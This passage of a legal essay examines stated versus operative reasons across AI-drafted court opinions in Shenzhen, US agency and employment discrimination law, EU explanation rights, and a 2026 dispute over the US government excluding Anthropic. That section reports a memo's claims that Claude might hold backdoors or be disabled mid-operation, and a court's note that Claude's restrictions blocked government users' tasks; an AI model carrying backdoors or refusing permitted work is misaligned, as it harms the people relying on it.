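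The effect of writing reasons does not seem to extend to some AI models. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, using about 50,000 decisions. Requiring reasons had little effect on the models' decisions. When the models were told to follow the law, fairness had little influence on their decisions anyway, so writing reasons could hardly make them more formalistic. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

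### Deciding first and drafting by machine in Shenzhen

A court in Shenzhen, in southern China, routinely works in the less protective order. The judge makes an initial decision, a language model generates reasoning to support it, and the judge revises that reasoning to produce the final judgment. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes the court's system as arguably the world's first systematic use of a language model to generate judicial opinions.

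Use of the system has spread quickly. By spring 2026, 23 intermediate and local courts in 11 provinces had adopted it, according to AsiaNews' *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent* (2026). Zheng's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (2026) reports that it covers 85 judicial procedures, from filing to preparing documents, and that courts in dozens more cities are due to receive it. The adoption figures count courts with access to the system, and some of these may not use it to draft reasons in this order. Tsinghua University and the company Modelbest together developed Faxin, a separate language model for China's courts, under the management of the People's Court Press, according to the University of Cologne's *AI for China's Courts* (2026).

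When a judge decides first and then has a language model draft the opinion, the "won't write" constraint largely disappears, because she never tries to write the argument and so doesn't discover that she can't. The model can produce a competent-looking opinion for either side of an open dispute, and perhaps a plausible one for the wrong side of a settled dispute. The judge also loses the period of forced reflection that seemed to reduce bias in Liu's experiments. She can still reflect while revising the draft, but by then she has committed to an outcome and is reading an argument for it.

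She may also have little time to do it. The Shenzhen court says its judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before. That is about three per working day.

Other constraints remain even when the judge does not draft the reasons herself. A higher court can still overturn a decision that the law does not support, and the judge is still responsible for it. The commitment to a general rule that Schauer describes also remains on paper, since the published reasons are just as general whoever drafts them. But the judge may not feel bound by a rule she did not formulate, and may not remember it. Litigants in China would also find it hard to hold her to the rule, because judges there may not cite most earlier decisions.

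Liu and Li argue that this arrangement could amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what judges already believe. The delegation experiment supports their concern, but their test on real judges gave mixed evidence. They also expect the arrangement to last no matter how much AI improves, because judges remain accountable for the outcome. The court's April 2026 guidelines forbid using AI to issue rulings or final decisions, and the court's president calls the system a supportive tool, according to Newsgd.

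A rule that reserves the decision for a person still allows the model to write first. The court could have the model draft the best opinion for each side and ask the judge to decide only after reading both. Liu cites a 2000 study in which car experts valuing cars were less susceptible to anchoring if researchers had prompted them to discuss opposing reasons. Two drafts might have a similar effect on a judge, and would at least show her when a dispute could reasonably go either way. The final opinion would still contain only the draft she chose, so a reader could not tell what made her prefer it.

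## What legal duties to give reasons secure

Courts reviewing an official's reasons can nearly always ask whether those reasons support the decision. They ask much less often whether the official acted on them, though they may refuse to uphold a decision if he says he acted on something else. Duties to give reasons also differ in who must state them and by when, and many courts check when reasons were given more closely than whether they are honest.

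### The grounds the agency gave at the time

American courts judge a federal agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave for it, a rule the Supreme Court established in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought shares in it while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering plans to reorganise it. The Commission, relying on earlier court decisions about people in positions of trust, refused to let the managers convert those shares into stock in the new company, as other shareholders could. The Supreme Court held that those decisions did not support the refusal. It would not uphold the refusal on any ground the Commission had not used, and sent the case back.

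The Commission then refused the managers again, this time citing its own experience of reorganisations, and in 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal. The *Chenery* rule would be satisfied whether the commissioners had that experience in mind from the start or were attached to the outcome and needed a better argument for it.

The rule does exclude some reasons that cannot have motivated the decision, because nobody at the agency had thought of them at the time. If the licensing chair had refused the application without giving a ground, and the board's lawyers had first noticed the missing safety report a year later, they could not have relied on its absence under *Chenery*. But the chair cited the missing report on the day he refused, so his reason satisfies the rule even though it was a pretext.

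An agency's reasons also have to be good enough. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a safety agency had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, arguing that people would detach the belts. The Supreme Court held that this was no reason to drop the airbag option. It said an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A new president had taken office a few months before the agency dropped the rule, and Justice Rehnquist, who dissented in part, thought a change of administration was a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reconsider its rules. The Court was testing the agency's argument, so it didn't need to establish how much the election had influenced the agency.

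### Questioning the official

The obvious way to discover an official's operative reason is to ask him under oath. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Secretary of Agriculture had set the maximum fees that stockyard firms could charge, and the firms' lawyers had him testify at length about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. The Supreme Court said that the trial court should not have allowed this questioning. Nobody may question a judge about how she reached a judgment, and the Court thought officials deserved the same protection. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, the Secretary could have testified more reliably about what he had read than about what had persuaded him.

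*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) allowed exceptions. A statute let the Secretary of Transportation fund a road through a public park only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. He approved a motorway through a park in Memphis without making formal findings, and produced sworn explanations only after residents sued. The Supreme Court called these "post hoc" rationalisations and told the trial court to review the file he had before him when he decided. If the file did not explain the decision, the court could question the officials involved. But where officials have made formal findings at the time, a court needs a strong showing of bad faith before it can question them, so an official who writes down a respectable reason is better protected from questioning than one who writes nothing.

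### A contrived reason for a census question

The best-known case of an American court looking behind an agency's stated reason is the Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, wanted the 2020 census to ask whether people were citizens. His stated reason was that the Department of Justice had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

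The Court first found that the decision was defensible. The Census Bureau preferred to use only existing government records, but this would have required it to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people. Adding a citizenship question to the census would have reduced that number to 13.8 million. The Bureau predicted that the question would lower the response rate of noncitizen households by 5.1%. Ross thought that the prediction was uncertain and that the more complete data was worth the risk, and the Court said the choice was his to make.

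The Court then turned to pretext, beginning with rules that favoured Ross. A court may not reject an agency's stated reasons simply because the agency might also have had unstated ones, and officials routinely consider politics without mentioning it. But the record in this case was unusually full, with more than 12,000 pages of internal material added after Ross filed a second memo revealing that he had been considering the question before the Department of Justice asked for it.

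Ross had started working on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing in the record suggested that he was thinking about voting rights. His director of policy didn't know why Ross wanted the question, but thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration review office to request the data, though neither enforces the Voting Rights Act. When that failed, he asked staff whether Ross could add the question without a request. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers showed interest only after Ross had personally contacted the Attorney General. Their letter drew heavily on contributions from Commerce, and the Justice Department later declined to talk with the Census Bureau about other ways of getting the data, which it presumably would have wanted to do if it had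 really needed the data.

The Court objected that Ross's only stated reason "seems to have been contrived". It did not object to his arriving with a policy in mind and having his staff look for a legal basis. SCOTUSblog reported that Chief Justice Roberts and the four liberal justices formed the majority on this point. They faulted Ross for pretext, not insincerity, since he may well have believed that the data would help enforce the Act.

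Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate rationale. He feared that opponents would allege pretext whenever they disliked a policy, and that courts would face endless disputes over evidence.

The ruling is narrower than he feared. The majority contrasted Ross's decision with the typical agency decision, which has both stated and unstated reasons. If Ross had cared even a little about enforcing the Act, the Court might have accepted his stated reason, even if he had cared far more about something else. The ruling therefore requires at most that the stated reason played some real part in the decision, and a challenger can enforce even that only with strong evidence.

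The Supreme Court also did not establish why Ross wanted the citizenship question. The trial court had found that his reasons were "unknown but unrelated" to the Voting Rights Act, which was enough to show pretext. The Supreme Court returned the matter to the Department of Commerce without ruling out the question. The government could have tried again with a better explanation, but it had little time before the forms had to be printed and gave up in July 2019.

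### New reasons for an old decision

A year later, the Supreme Court returned to the timing of reasons in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, ended a programme that shielded from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. She relied on the Attorney General's view that the programme was unlawful. A trial judge found this explanation inadequate and gave the department time to improve it. Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, then wrote a memo that kept Duke's decision and added policy reasons.

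The Supreme Court refused to consider the new reasons. Nielsen could have made a new decision and defended it on those grounds, but she could not use them to defend Duke's. Duke's explanation failed because she had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the programme's other benefits, or how much people had come to depend on the programme. Justice Kavanaugh objected in dissent that the rule against later rationalisations exists to stop lawyers inventing arguments in court, whereas Nielsen was head of the agency.

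Nielsen's policy reasons may well have moved her in 2018. They may even have moved Duke in 2017, since officials don't always write down everything that influenced them. The Court did not need to find out, because the rule limits an agency to the reasons it gave when it acted. The rule also gives cautious officials an incentive to list every ground they can think of, including some that made no difference to them, which makes the decision easier to defend but the list less reliable as evidence of what caused it.

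### Late reasons in English and European Union law

English law has no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes impose one. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), a family had left their home in Greece and asked a London council for housing. The council refused on the ground that they had made themselves homeless intentionally. The family had said that relatives were harassing them, but the council wrote that it was not satisfied this had happened. After the family went to court, a housing officer swore that the real reason was his conclusion that they could reasonably have stayed in Greece even if the harassment had happened.

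The Court of Appeal would not uphold the refusal on this basis. It said that late evidence should generally be for "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction". An official may correct a slip or clear up an ambiguity, but can't replace the reason in the letter with another.

The officer may have been telling the truth, in which case the court declined to uphold the decision on the reason the council had acted on, because the council had stated a different one. There are good grounds for this, since the family had to decide from the letter whether to challenge the refusal, and a court that accepted replacement reasons would encourage councils to invent them. But although the rule lets people rely on the stated reason, it can keep a court from finding out why the council refused.

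An English authority defending its decision in court also owes a duty of candour, which requires it to explain fully and fairly how it reached the decision. This comes closer to requiring a causal explanation. However, the duty helps only people who bring a case, and officials can disclose only what they know about their own thinking.

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU institutions to state reasons for all their legal acts, from general regulations to decisions about a single company. The EU Court of Justice has held that the statement must show the institution's reasoning clearly enough for the people concerned to understand it and for a court to review it. The institution must normally give the statement together with the decision, and can't make up for omitting it by explaining its reasons in court.

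Under Article 296, the court asks whether the institution has given an adequate statement of reasons. An applicant who thinks the reasons are false must bring a separate claim for misuse of powers, with objective, relevant and consistent evidence that the institution acted solely or mainly for a purpose other than the one for which it was given the power. Many EU acts come from bodies whose members may have voted for the same text for different reasons, in which case there is no single operative reason to report.

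### Two courts on why the US government excluded Anthropic

In 2026, two American courts reached opposite conclusions about why the government had excluded a supplier. Anthropic supplied its AI model, Claude, to the Department of War (the Department of Defense's new name) on terms that prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and on 26 February Anthropic publicly refused. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a risk to the military supply chain. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. He formally made the designation on 3 March, on grounds of national security.

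Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its public statements on AI safety, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. Because Hegseth had used two statutes, Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the argument in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). She concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department, dated three days after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the model might contain backdoors. The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access, and it did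 not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot alter or shut down a model once the Department has it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" AI models. Its only remaining claim was that it could no longer trust the company.

Lin also found the government's behaviour hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. On 24 February, Hegseth had threatened either to designate Anthropic a risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude. Using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here". The government later discussed using Anthropic's new model, Mythos, in sensitive work. In court, the government also cited a press article about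 an internal memo in which Amodei had attacked the Department, but the article was dated 4 March, and nothing suggested that the government had known about the memo when Hegseth signed the designation.

Some of this evidence has an innocent explanation. If the danger lay in the contract terms, a new contract would have removed it, so it made sense to keep negotiating. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic as a hostile party whose product might contain backdoors.

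On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled the other way by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the security ground, noting that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users more than once, and that a dispute had arisen over Claude's use in a military operation. The majority also found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion, in a passage that appears in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Department included it in a $200 million contract in July 2025. The Department also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long article in January 2026 calling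 for limits on AI weapons, and it acted only when Anthropic finally refused the contract term.

This is a version of the counterfactual test, and it is good evidence that the refusal mattered but weaker evidence that the criticism did not. To judge whether the criticism mattered, one would want to know how the Department would have treated a company that refused the same term quietly. Anthropic's final refusal was itself a public statement, so the two possible causes occurred together. Michael cited both in his memo, writing that the risk had increased because of the company's contract terms and had increased further because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In his announcement, Hegseth likewise attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and demanded full access to its models. The D.C. Circuit thought rhetoric like Hegseth's was seldom a sound basis for judging whether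 an official had acted lawfully, whereas Lin treated it as evidence of his motives.

The courts also framed the causal question differently. Lin first asked whether speech had been a "substantial motivating factor", according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). She then asked whether the government had rebutted that showing. The D.C. Circuit asked whether speech had caused the exclusion. A dispute over contract terms also does less to explain the wider measures Lin was reviewing, including the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. Anthropic may have lost its place as a supplier because of the refusal, and the criticism may have made the penalty harsher.

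The two rulings may not be final. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* (2026) reported no further action in California as of October.

### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

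A court can sometimes protect a person against a possible pretext without deciding whether there was one. In August 2025, President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. The law allows him to remove governors only "for cause", and his letter cited allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Cook denies wrongdoing and says the allegations were a pretext for removing her because of her decisions on interest rates.

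On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Cook could stay in office while her case continued. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Trump had not given her the procedural protections the statute required, so she could not properly dispute the charges. Roberts left open what she had done, according to Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026). The Court also did not decide whether the charges were a pretext. But Roberts warned that without such constraints any misstep could provide "a ready pretext for a governor's removal", and that governors would have this in mind when they voted.

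A chance to answer the charges should protect Cook if they are false, but if they are true, answering them will not reveal whether they motivated the president. Similarly, the licence applicant could not discover the chair's real reason by checking whether her report was missing.

On the same day, the Court held that presidents may dismiss the heads of most other independent agencies at will. Presidents no longer need a pretext to dismiss them, but only because the ruling removed the officials' protection from dismissal without cause. AP reported at the time that the administration was appealing against a lower court's ruling in Cook's favour. Trump called the Supreme Court's decision "strictly procedural" and promised to take "appropriate action".

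### Explanations of automated decisions

Some people affected by automated decisions in the European Union have a right to something closer to a causal explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the EU Court of Justice interpreted in a dispute over a phone contract. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* describes how a customer in Austria was refused a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. She asked how the system had reached its result, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not told her enough.

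In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". The customer has to be able to understand how the system used her data, so handing over a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

The word "actually" rules out a plausible story about what a credit check might have considered. It also gives a reviewer something to verify. If the company claims its method is a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. A court could have an expert rerun the formula with one fact changed, but it can't rerun the licensing chair's decision that way.

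However, the counterfactual explanation that the Court suggested can mislead when a result has more than one sufficient cause. If the customer's address and her short credit history were each enough to fail her, a company that varied one fact at a time could truthfully report that neither made a difference.

The company also doesn't have to defend the decision in its explanation. If the system marked the customer down for moving house twice in a year, the company satisfies this duty by telling her so, even if she could fairly reply that this is a poor reason to refuse someone a €10 phone contract. It doesn't have to explain why its staff chose that formula, or why the phone operator relied on it, although those choices also helped cause the refusal.

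Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that a person makes with the help of certain AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or to assess creditworthiness. If such a decision significantly affects someone and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the "main elements" of the decision. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. EU legislators have since postponed the main duties for these systems to 2 December 2027, so the right may have little practical effect before then.

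The system's role in a decision is a causal question, and the people describing it may not know the answer. A recruiter might sincerely say that she treated an applicant's score as one factor among several, when in fact seeing it first had anchored her whole assessment. The phrase "main elements" is vaguer, because it could mean either the considerations that led her to the decision or the grounds on which she would defend it. An organisation worried about being sued will probably give the second.

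### The kind of reason each duty secures

The First Amendment appears in the table for contrast, because it forbids a motive without requiring anyone to state a reason.

| Legal rule | Who must state what, and when | Whether a court asks if the stated reason was operative | What it secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agency decisions | The agency states its grounds when it acts | Rarely, and only on strong evidence of bad faith | A justifying reason that the agency adopted at the time |
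| First Amendment | Nobody has to state anything | It asks whether protected speech caused the action | The absence of one forbidden operative reason |
| Removal of a Federal Reserve governor | The president states a cause and lets the governor answer it before removal | The Supreme Court has not decided | A justifying reason that the governor can dispute |
| English statutory duties, after *Ermakov* | The authority gives its reasons with the decision | Not usually, and a different reason offered later will not save the decision | A stated reason that the authority cannot replace |
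| Article 296 TFEU | The EU institution states its reasons in the act itself | Only in a separate claim for misuse of powers | A justifying reason clear enough for a court to review |
| General Data Protection Regulation | The company explains the automated procedure when the person asks | It can check whether the company described the procedure it actually applied | A causal explanation of the automated step |
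| Article 86 of the AI Act | The organisation using the system explains its role and the decision's main elements when the person asks | Unclear | A causal explanation of the system's role, and possibly only a justifying reason for the rest |

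## Proving pretext and mixed motives in employment discrimination

In most of the United States, an employer may dismiss someone for any reason, good or bad, or for none, unless a statute forbids the reason. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to act "because of" someone's race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Courts applying it must therefore look beyond whether the employer had a defensible reason, which is usually where they stop when reviewing government agencies. If a manager dismisses a Black employee for lateness but would have ignored the same lateness in a white employee, the employer has broken the law even though the Black employee was late. A manager who dismisses people for supporting a particular football team has acted unreasonably but has not violated Title VII.

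*Domanic v. Christian Brothers Automotive Corporation* (Duncan, 2026) is an unusually clear example of how much can depend on the operative reason. Duncan wrote the opinion for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Christian Brothers, a chain of car-repair shops, offers franchises only to Christians, and it turned down Evan Domanic because he was Jewish. Domanic is Jewish by both ancestry and religion. He sued under a nineteenth-century statute on contracts that forbids discrimination against ethnic Jews but does not cover religion, so the refusal would have been unlawful if the company had acted on his ancestry. At least two of its franchisees were ethnic Jews who professed Christianity, which comes close to testing whether it would have accepted Domanic if he had been Christian with the same ancestry. Domanic lost because he had no evidence that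 the religious policy hid an ethnic one.

### The three steps

Few employers admit to a forbidden reason, so courts need a way to infer one. The usual method comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, lost his job at the aircraft maker in a 1964 round of layoffs. He blamed racism and joined a "stall-in", in which activists stopped their cars across the roads to the plant at the start of the morning shift. When the company advertised for mechanics in July 1965, Green applied. It rejected him, citing the stall-in and a later protest in which someone padlocked an office building with employees inside.

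The Court set out three steps. The employee first presents a *prima facie case*, meaning enough evidence to require an answer. Green had to show that he belonged to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified for a job the company was trying to fill, that it rejected him, and that it went on looking for people with his qualifications. These facts rule out the most common innocent explanations, such as the lack of a vacancy, and create a presumption of discrimination, so an employer that offers no explanation at this point loses.

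At the second step, the employer states a lawful reason. The stall-in was a sufficient reason, since Title VII does not oblige a company to rehire someone who has deliberately blocked its gates. The employee can then try to show that the stated reason is a pretext. The Court thought that evidence of white employees keeping their jobs after comparably serious acts against the company would be especially relevant. The company could refuse to rehire people who had acted unlawfully against it, but "only if this criterion is applied alike to members of all races".

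The employer's step requires it only to produce evidence of a lawful reason. In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), a state agency had dismissed a woman and kept a man, and an appeals court required the agency to prove that it had lawful reasons and that the man was better qualified. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an employer "need not persuade the court that it was actually motivated" by the reason it offers. The appeals court had feared that employers would make up respectable reasons. The Supreme Court replied that the reason must be clear and fairly specific, that employers will normally want to prove the facts behind it anyway, and that the employee can demand documents and see the government's file on her complaint.

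An employer can therefore pass the second step by giving a reason that would justify the decision, whether or not that reason actually led to it. But this also gives the employee a specific reason to challenge, and she doesn't need the exceptional evidence of bad faith that someone challenging a federal agency would need.

### What a false reason proves

Melvin Hicks, a Black shift commander at a Missouri halfway house, had a satisfactory record until new managers arrived in 1984. Within six months they had suspended, reprimanded, demoted and dismissed him. They said he had broken too many rules and that the violations were serious. The trial judge did not believe these were the real reasons. Hicks was the only supervisor they had punished for his subordinates' violations, they had treated worse conduct by his colleagues leniently, and his boss had provoked the final quarrel so that Hicks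 would threaten him. Hicks still lost, because the judge thought he had proved a "crusade to terminate him" but had not proved that the motive was racial rather than personal.

In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court held by five to four that an employee does not automatically win by discrediting all the employer's stated reasons, as an appeals court had ruled. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that to show a pretext for discrimination, an employee must show both that the stated reason was false and that discrimination was the real one. A judge or jury may infer discrimination from the falsity without further evidence, but doesn't have to.

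The dissenters objected that this puts an employer that lies in a better position than one that says nothing. They also thought it unfair to make employees disprove every lawful motive that a judge might find in the record. Hicks's employer, for example, had never claimed that it dismissed him out of personal dislike. Scalia answered that Title VII does not punish perjury, and that a company usually has to rely on an employee, often a fairly junior one, to describe that employee's own state of mind. The second point has some force, because a witness can be sincerely wrong about why he acted. But it doesn't help an employee who must prepare to disprove a motive that nobody has mentioned.

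An employer's false explanation is good evidence of discrimination but not conclusive, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the other facts of a case make discrimination 30% likely. Suppose also that employers give a false reason 90% of the time when they discriminated and 20% of the time when they did not. Of 1,000 such cases, 300 involve discrimination, and the employer gives a false reason in 270 of those and in 140 of the other 700. Discrimination therefore occurred in 270 of the 410 cases with a false reason, or about 66%. Civil courts need only be more than 50% sure, so a judge who accepted these figures should find for the employee.

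The result depends heavily on the starting figures, which are unknown and presumably differ between workplaces. In the table, the 90% figure stays the same and the other two vary.

| Probability of discrimination before the explanation | How often innocent employers give a false reason | Probability after proof that the reason was false |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 19% |
| 30% | 20% | 66% |
| 30% | 50% | 44% |
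| 60% | 20% | 87% |

Scalia described a case that would belong near the top row. A minority group makes up 10% of the local labour market but 40% of a company's workforce, and a hiring officer from that group rejects an applicant from the same group. The company later dismisses the hiring officer and has to rely on this resentful former employee to explain the decision. A jury may well disbelieve the explanation, but discrimination remains unlikely. A rule requiring a finding of discrimination whenever the employer's explanation is found false would make the company liable anyway.

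The third row applies where innocent employers often give false reasons. They may be hiding something lawful but embarrassing, such as a wish to give the job to a nephew, or they may be confabulating. The more often people innocently misstate their reasons, the less a false reason proves. *Slicing & Dicing of Individual Disparate Treatment Law* reports a related criticism of the first step by the law professor Deborah Malamud. She thought the Court required too little for a prima facie case for that and disbelief of the employer alone to compel a judgment for the plaintiff. In the example, a qualified applicant's rejection may not raise the probability of discrimination to 30%.

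After *Hicks*, some appeals courts demanded separate evidence of discrimination even when the employee had shown that the employer's stated reason was false. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this requirement in *Reeves v Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000). The company had dismissed Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor, supposedly for careless attendance records. He showed that he had kept them properly, and a jury found that the company had dismissed him because of his age. The Court unanimously restored the verdict. It reasoned that people often lie to hide guilt and that an employer is in the best position to give its actual reason, so discrimination may be the most likely explanation once the stated reason is shown to be false. Fuller (2000), in *U.S. Supreme Court Adopts “Pretext Only” Approach*, describes the decision as the end of the "pretext plus" standard. But the Court added that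 proving the reason false will sometimes not be enough, for instance where the record clearly shows a different, lawful motive.

### Evidence that something else moved the employer

Reeves could dispute his employer's facts, but Green could not deny that he had blocked the road. When an employer can cite real misconduct, as the licensing chair could cite the missing safety report, the employee has to show that the misconduct wasn't why the employer acted.

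The usual evidence is a *comparator*, a colleague of another race or sex who did much the same thing and was treated better. This is only a rough version of the counterfactual test, because colleagues also differ in rank, record and manager. A small workplace may have no suitable comparator, and courts disagree about how much the lack of one should matter. Bravo, a Texas teacher, claimed he was dismissed because of his Mexican American ancestry, and in 2026 the Fifth Circuit rejected his claim because he couldn't identify a comparator. In 2023 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, had allowed an employee to go to trial without one.

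Employees can also point to *shifting explanations*. A company might blame a reorganisation in the dismissal letter, poor performance in its reply to the government's investigators, and rudeness at trial. If a public body changed its reasons this way, American courts, and English courts since *Ermakov*, would generally refuse to uphold its decision on the later ones. A company in a discrimination case may offer later reasons, but a jury may treat the changes as a sign that none of the reasons is true. The inference is weaker if several managers took part in the decision and each gave the reason that had persuaded them.

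*Departures from policy* are suspicious for a similar reason. If a company always gives a written warning before dismissing someone, and skips it once, it needs to explain why. Following the policy exactly doesn't prove much, however, because a supervisor can apply it correctly to accurate reports and still have gone looking for those reports. In *Phillips v. Enterprise Products Company* (2026), the Fifth Circuit describes a system under which the energy company may dismiss a driver who collects 100 penalty points in twelve months. Justin Phillips, a Black driver, had complained that his supervisor punished him for things that white drivers got away with. According to the legal website Casemine, he alleged that the supervisor then asked around for more bad reports to push him over a threshold, and the evidence included the words "Perfect! Exactly what I needed." The court sent his claim back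 for trial.

Timing matters most in retaliation cases, where an employee says the employer punished him for complaining about discrimination. In the Fifth Circuit's *Holloway v. Procter & Gamble Manufacturing Company* (2026), Brandon Holloway said he had complained to a manager a few weeks before the company dismissed him. But an audit that same month also found that he had broken purchasing rules for a second time, so either the complaint or the violation could explain his dismissal in December. The court requires significant evidence beyond timing, and he had little. The rule is sensible when another event around the same time could innocently explain the dismissal, but it would be harder to defend if an employee with a clean record lost her job the morning after she complained.

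### Honest mistakes

Suppose a hospital dismisses a nurse for stealing drugs, and a month later the drugs turn up in the wrong cupboard. Most federal appeals courts follow an *honest-belief rule*, under which the hospital's reason is not a pretext if it honestly believed she stole them. In *Burdine*, the Court similarly said that misjudging applicants' qualifications does not in itself break the law, though it may be evidence of pretext. Some courts require more than an honest belief. In *Smith v. Chrysler Corp.* (1998), the Sixth Circuit held that an employer must also show that it reasonably relied on particular facts it had at the time.

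The rule follows from the causal question, because a false belief can cause a manager's decision just as a true one can. But an employer that proves only that it believed its stated facts has not proved that it acted on them. The licensing chair honestly believed that the safety report was missing.

Prejudice may also have produced the belief. A manager might accept a thin accusation against a Black nurse that he would have questioned if a colleague had made it against a white one. Like the judge who disbelieved a witness because of his accent, he would sincerely report the reason he acted on. Lawyers disagree about whether Title VII covers bias the decision-maker is unaware of. The statute's phrase "because of" could easily include such bias, but a court that looks only for a lie would miss it. Evidence of how he had handled accusations against white nurses would be more useful than further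 questions about his honesty.

### When the decision-maker is the only innocent party

Vincent Staub worked as a technician at an Illinois hospital and served in the army reserve, which two of his supervisors resented. One gave him a written warning that he said was baseless, and the other later reported that he had disobeyed it. The head of human resources read his file and dismissed him. Staub did not claim that she was hostile to reservists. She acted on a lawful reason, but the supervisors who had supplied it had an unlawful motive.

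In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of forbidden hostility, intends to bring about a dismissal or similar penalty, and causes it fairly directly. American lawyers call this "cat's paw" liability, after a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire. An investigation by someone else does not automatically protect the employer, especially if the investigator relies on the biased supervisor's account. The statute in *Staub* concerned military service, but courts apply the same reasoning to Title VII.

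The UK Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Jhuti* (2019). Kamaljeet Jhuti had reported suspected breaches of the rules at work, and her line manager retaliated by making it falsely appear that she was performing poorly. A second manager, who knew too little to realise this, dismissed her for poor performance. British law protects whistleblowers if their disclosure was the reason, or the principal reason, for dismissal. The Supreme Court overturned the Court of Appeal's ruling that only the second manager's reason counted. It held that if someone above an employee in the hierarchy wants her dismissed for one reason, but hides it behind an invented reason that the decision-maker adopts, the hidden reason is the reason for the dismissal.

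The British judges attributed the line manager's reason to the company, while the American judges treated the supervisor's hostility as a cause and asked how directly it led to the dismissal. The American approach seems to reach further, since it could cover a supervisor who invents nothing but reports only the genuine faults of people he wants to be rid of. Under either approach, the employer can lose even if the person who signed the letter truthfully stated the reason she acted on.

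### How easily people find a neutral reason

Several experiments suggest that people who favour one group can usually find a respectable criterion that supports their choice. In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (2004), Michael Norton, Joseph Vandello and John Darley asked male students to choose between two candidates for a construction job, one with more education and the other with more experience. When the students didn't know the candidates' sex, about three-quarters chose the better-educated one, and about as many did so when that candidate was a man competing with a woman. When the woman was better educated, only 43% chose her, and fewer students rated education as the most important criterion.

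In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked participants to assess applicants for police chief, some of whom had formal education while others were "streetwise". Participants thought education mattered less to the job when a woman had it, although they did not think the women had less education than equally qualified men. The bias disappeared when participants had to commit to their criteria before they learned the applicant's sex.

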